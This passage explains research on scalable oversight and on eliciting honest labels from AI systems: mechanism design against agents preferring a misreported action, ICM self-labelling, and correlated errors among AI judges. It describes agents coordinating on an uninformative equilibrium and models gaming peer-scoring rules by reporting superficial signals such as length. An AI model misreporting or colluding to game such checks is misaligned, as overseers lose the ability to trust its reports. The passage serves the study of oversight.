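Stronger guarantees are possible if the evaluator knows more. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies AI agents that take actions as well as report information. In one example with two agents, the state of the world is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is 1, both agents receive the signal H. If it is 0, one receives H and the other L. The human wants each agent to choose the action, 0 or 1, that matches the state, but the agents always prefer action 1.

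An agent with signal H believes the other has H with probability 2/3, and an agent with signal L is certain that the other has H. The mechanism treats each report as a forecast of the other agent's report and scores it with the quadratic rule:

| Agent's report | Score if the other reports H | Score if the other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent with signal H expects 5/9 for reporting H and 1/3 for claiming L. An agent with signal L expects 1 for reporting L and 7/9 for claiming H. Honest reports reveal the state, and the mechanism then sets the action both agents must take. It cancels the benefit they would get from action 1 and imposes an infinite penalty for disobeying.

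More generally, Bergemann and colleagues prove that this approach can implement any rule the agents are able to follow. The designer must know what each possible type of agent wants and believes about the others, different types must have different beliefs, and rewards must have no upper or lower limit. They present the result as a benchmark rather than a practical design. Qiu and colleagues do not need to know these beliefs, because the predictor supplies the probabilities.

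Even with all this knowledge, the example has an uninformative equilibrium. If the first agent always reports H and the second always reports L, neither gains by changing its report alone. The second agent always scores 1, which is more than the 2/3 it would average if both were honest.

### Labels that predict one another

Mutual prediction can also work with a single model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training from human feedback. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of "true" and "false" labels such that the model can predict each label from all the others. The score of a set of labels is

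α × Σ ln P(label *i* | item *i*, all the other labels) − number of contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is needed because labelling everything "true" would also make the labels easy to predict. The rules for contradictions are simple, for example that two different answers to a problem cannot both be correct.

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it labels another item, or relabels an old one, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves, and occasionally keeps one that lowers the score to avoid getting stuck.

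The researchers then trained the model on these labels and measured its accuracy on new items. They compared this with training on correct labels or, for the choice of the more helpful and harmless reply, on labels from people:

| Task | Correct or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
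| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

People were right only 60% of the time on the last task, so the model learned to do better than human raters could have taught it. On the third task, the test labels were majority votes of four people, while each human training label came from one person, so part of the advantage may come from avoiding the noise in single judgements.

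Wen, Ankner and colleagues also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained on ICM labels instead of human ones. On average the assistant did as well as one trained with human labels. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored it higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and programming.

ICM can bring out only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance. This failure is harmless, because no supervisor would expect a model to infer such a rule. The problem is more serious if a different concept is more prominent in the model than the truth.

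*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that ICM, debate and some other forms of self-training all optimize, exactly or approximately, for the set of answers that is most probable as a whole under the pretrained model. If so, they may share this weakness, and combining them would not provide an independent check.

Other methods still compare separate models. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) scores two models by the determinant of the table of their joint answers. For two honest raters in the batch with 70 correct answers, the two kinds of agreement have frequencies of 0.46 and 0.22, and each kind of disagreement has a frequency of 0.16, so the determinant is 0.46 × 0.22 − 0.16² = 0.076. A model that always gives the same answer gets 0, and misreporting cannot increase the determinant's size. But if half the answers are long and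 both models report length instead, the determinant is 0.25, so the rule is as vulnerable to superficial signals as the earlier peer payments.

### When something is more prominent than truth

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) raised the concern about prominent features before ICM. It studied a method that searches a model's internal activity for a feature with opposite values for a statement and its negation. The paper proved that arbitrary features can satisfy this requirement as well as knowledge does. In its experiments, unsupervised methods seemed to find whatever feature was most prominent.

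*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested newer methods on data that more closely resembled cases where supervision is difficult. It did not test ICM itself, but included a method that needs less compute and reportedly reaches similar accuracy by repeatedly relabeling examples using the model's previous labels.

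They added distracting features to pairs of mathematics solutions, one correct and one incorrect. In one version, a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution. In others, the chosen solution had extra punctuation or a different tense. The more prominent the feature, the less accurate the methods became. Most methods also sorted statements from a fact-checking website by political leaning, even when the prompt asked which were true.

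They also tried unbalanced data, such as training on computer commands of which 99% or 100% were safe and then looking for malicious ones. They also mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer, to see whether the methods would assign less confidence to the opinions.

Every existing method did significantly worse on these datasets than on ones without the added difficulties. The researchers tried combining several unsupervised predictions, hoping one would track the truth, and adding correct labels from much easier tasks. Both approaches sometimes helped, but not reliably.

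A prominent feature causes errors in these methods, just as an easily observed signal does in peer payments. Human raters have to converge on judging by length or tone, but a single model can apply the same criterion to every output without coordinating with anyone. Its labels can therefore be perfectly coherent and still reflect something other than the truth.

### Models that make the same mistakes

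Using several models as judges should help if their mistakes differ. But developers train them on similar text with similar methods, so they may have learned the same misconceptions. Goel and colleagues measured how similar models' mistakes are in *Great Models Think Alike* (2025). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. Unlike ordinary agreement, this rate doesn't rise just because both models are usually right. It was substantially higher for accurate models and for models with the same developer or architecture. More accurate judges may therefore also make more similar mistakes.

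Later measurements show how much information this costs:

- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges. By the formula for effective crowd size, they count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 in total, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one.
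- Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The most accurate judges were more strongly correlated, even when they came from different companies.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

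Switching to a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper systems specialised for such judgements and found that their errors were correlated too.

de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026), in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, pooled the labels of eleven models from six developers. They used 1,000 texts from each of four collections with human labels, and tried two prompts on one of them. The last two columns give macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts every category equally:

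| Task | Agreement among models (alpha) | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.90 | 0.874 | 0.913 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.91 | 0.952 | 0.961 |
| Types of encyclopedia entry | 0.93 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| Reasons for a scientific citation, detailed prompt | 0.68 | 0.791 | 0.819 |
| Reasons for a scientific citation, short prompt | 0.57 | 0.757 | 0.767 |

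The majority was never more accurate than the best model, but it was more accurate than most individual models, which is useful when nobody knows which one is best. Agreement with the majority was a poor way to identify the best model. On news topics, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate model but ranked tenth of eleven in agreement with the majority. Grok 4.1 Fast agreed most often, although it was five percentage points less accurate than Gemini. A rule that rewarded models for agreeing with the majority would have favoured Grok over Gemini.

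Shared errors also make comparisons between AI systems look more certain than they are. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis treated the judges' errors as independent. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy, find their shared mistakes and choose a voting method before applying it to new data.

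Qiu and colleagues suggest that including people among the participants could also make the errors more varied. People would only have to write answers, and the predictor would supply the probabilities. Someone with unusual knowledge might expose a mistake that all the models share, but only if other participants know enough for that person's answer to help predict theirs.
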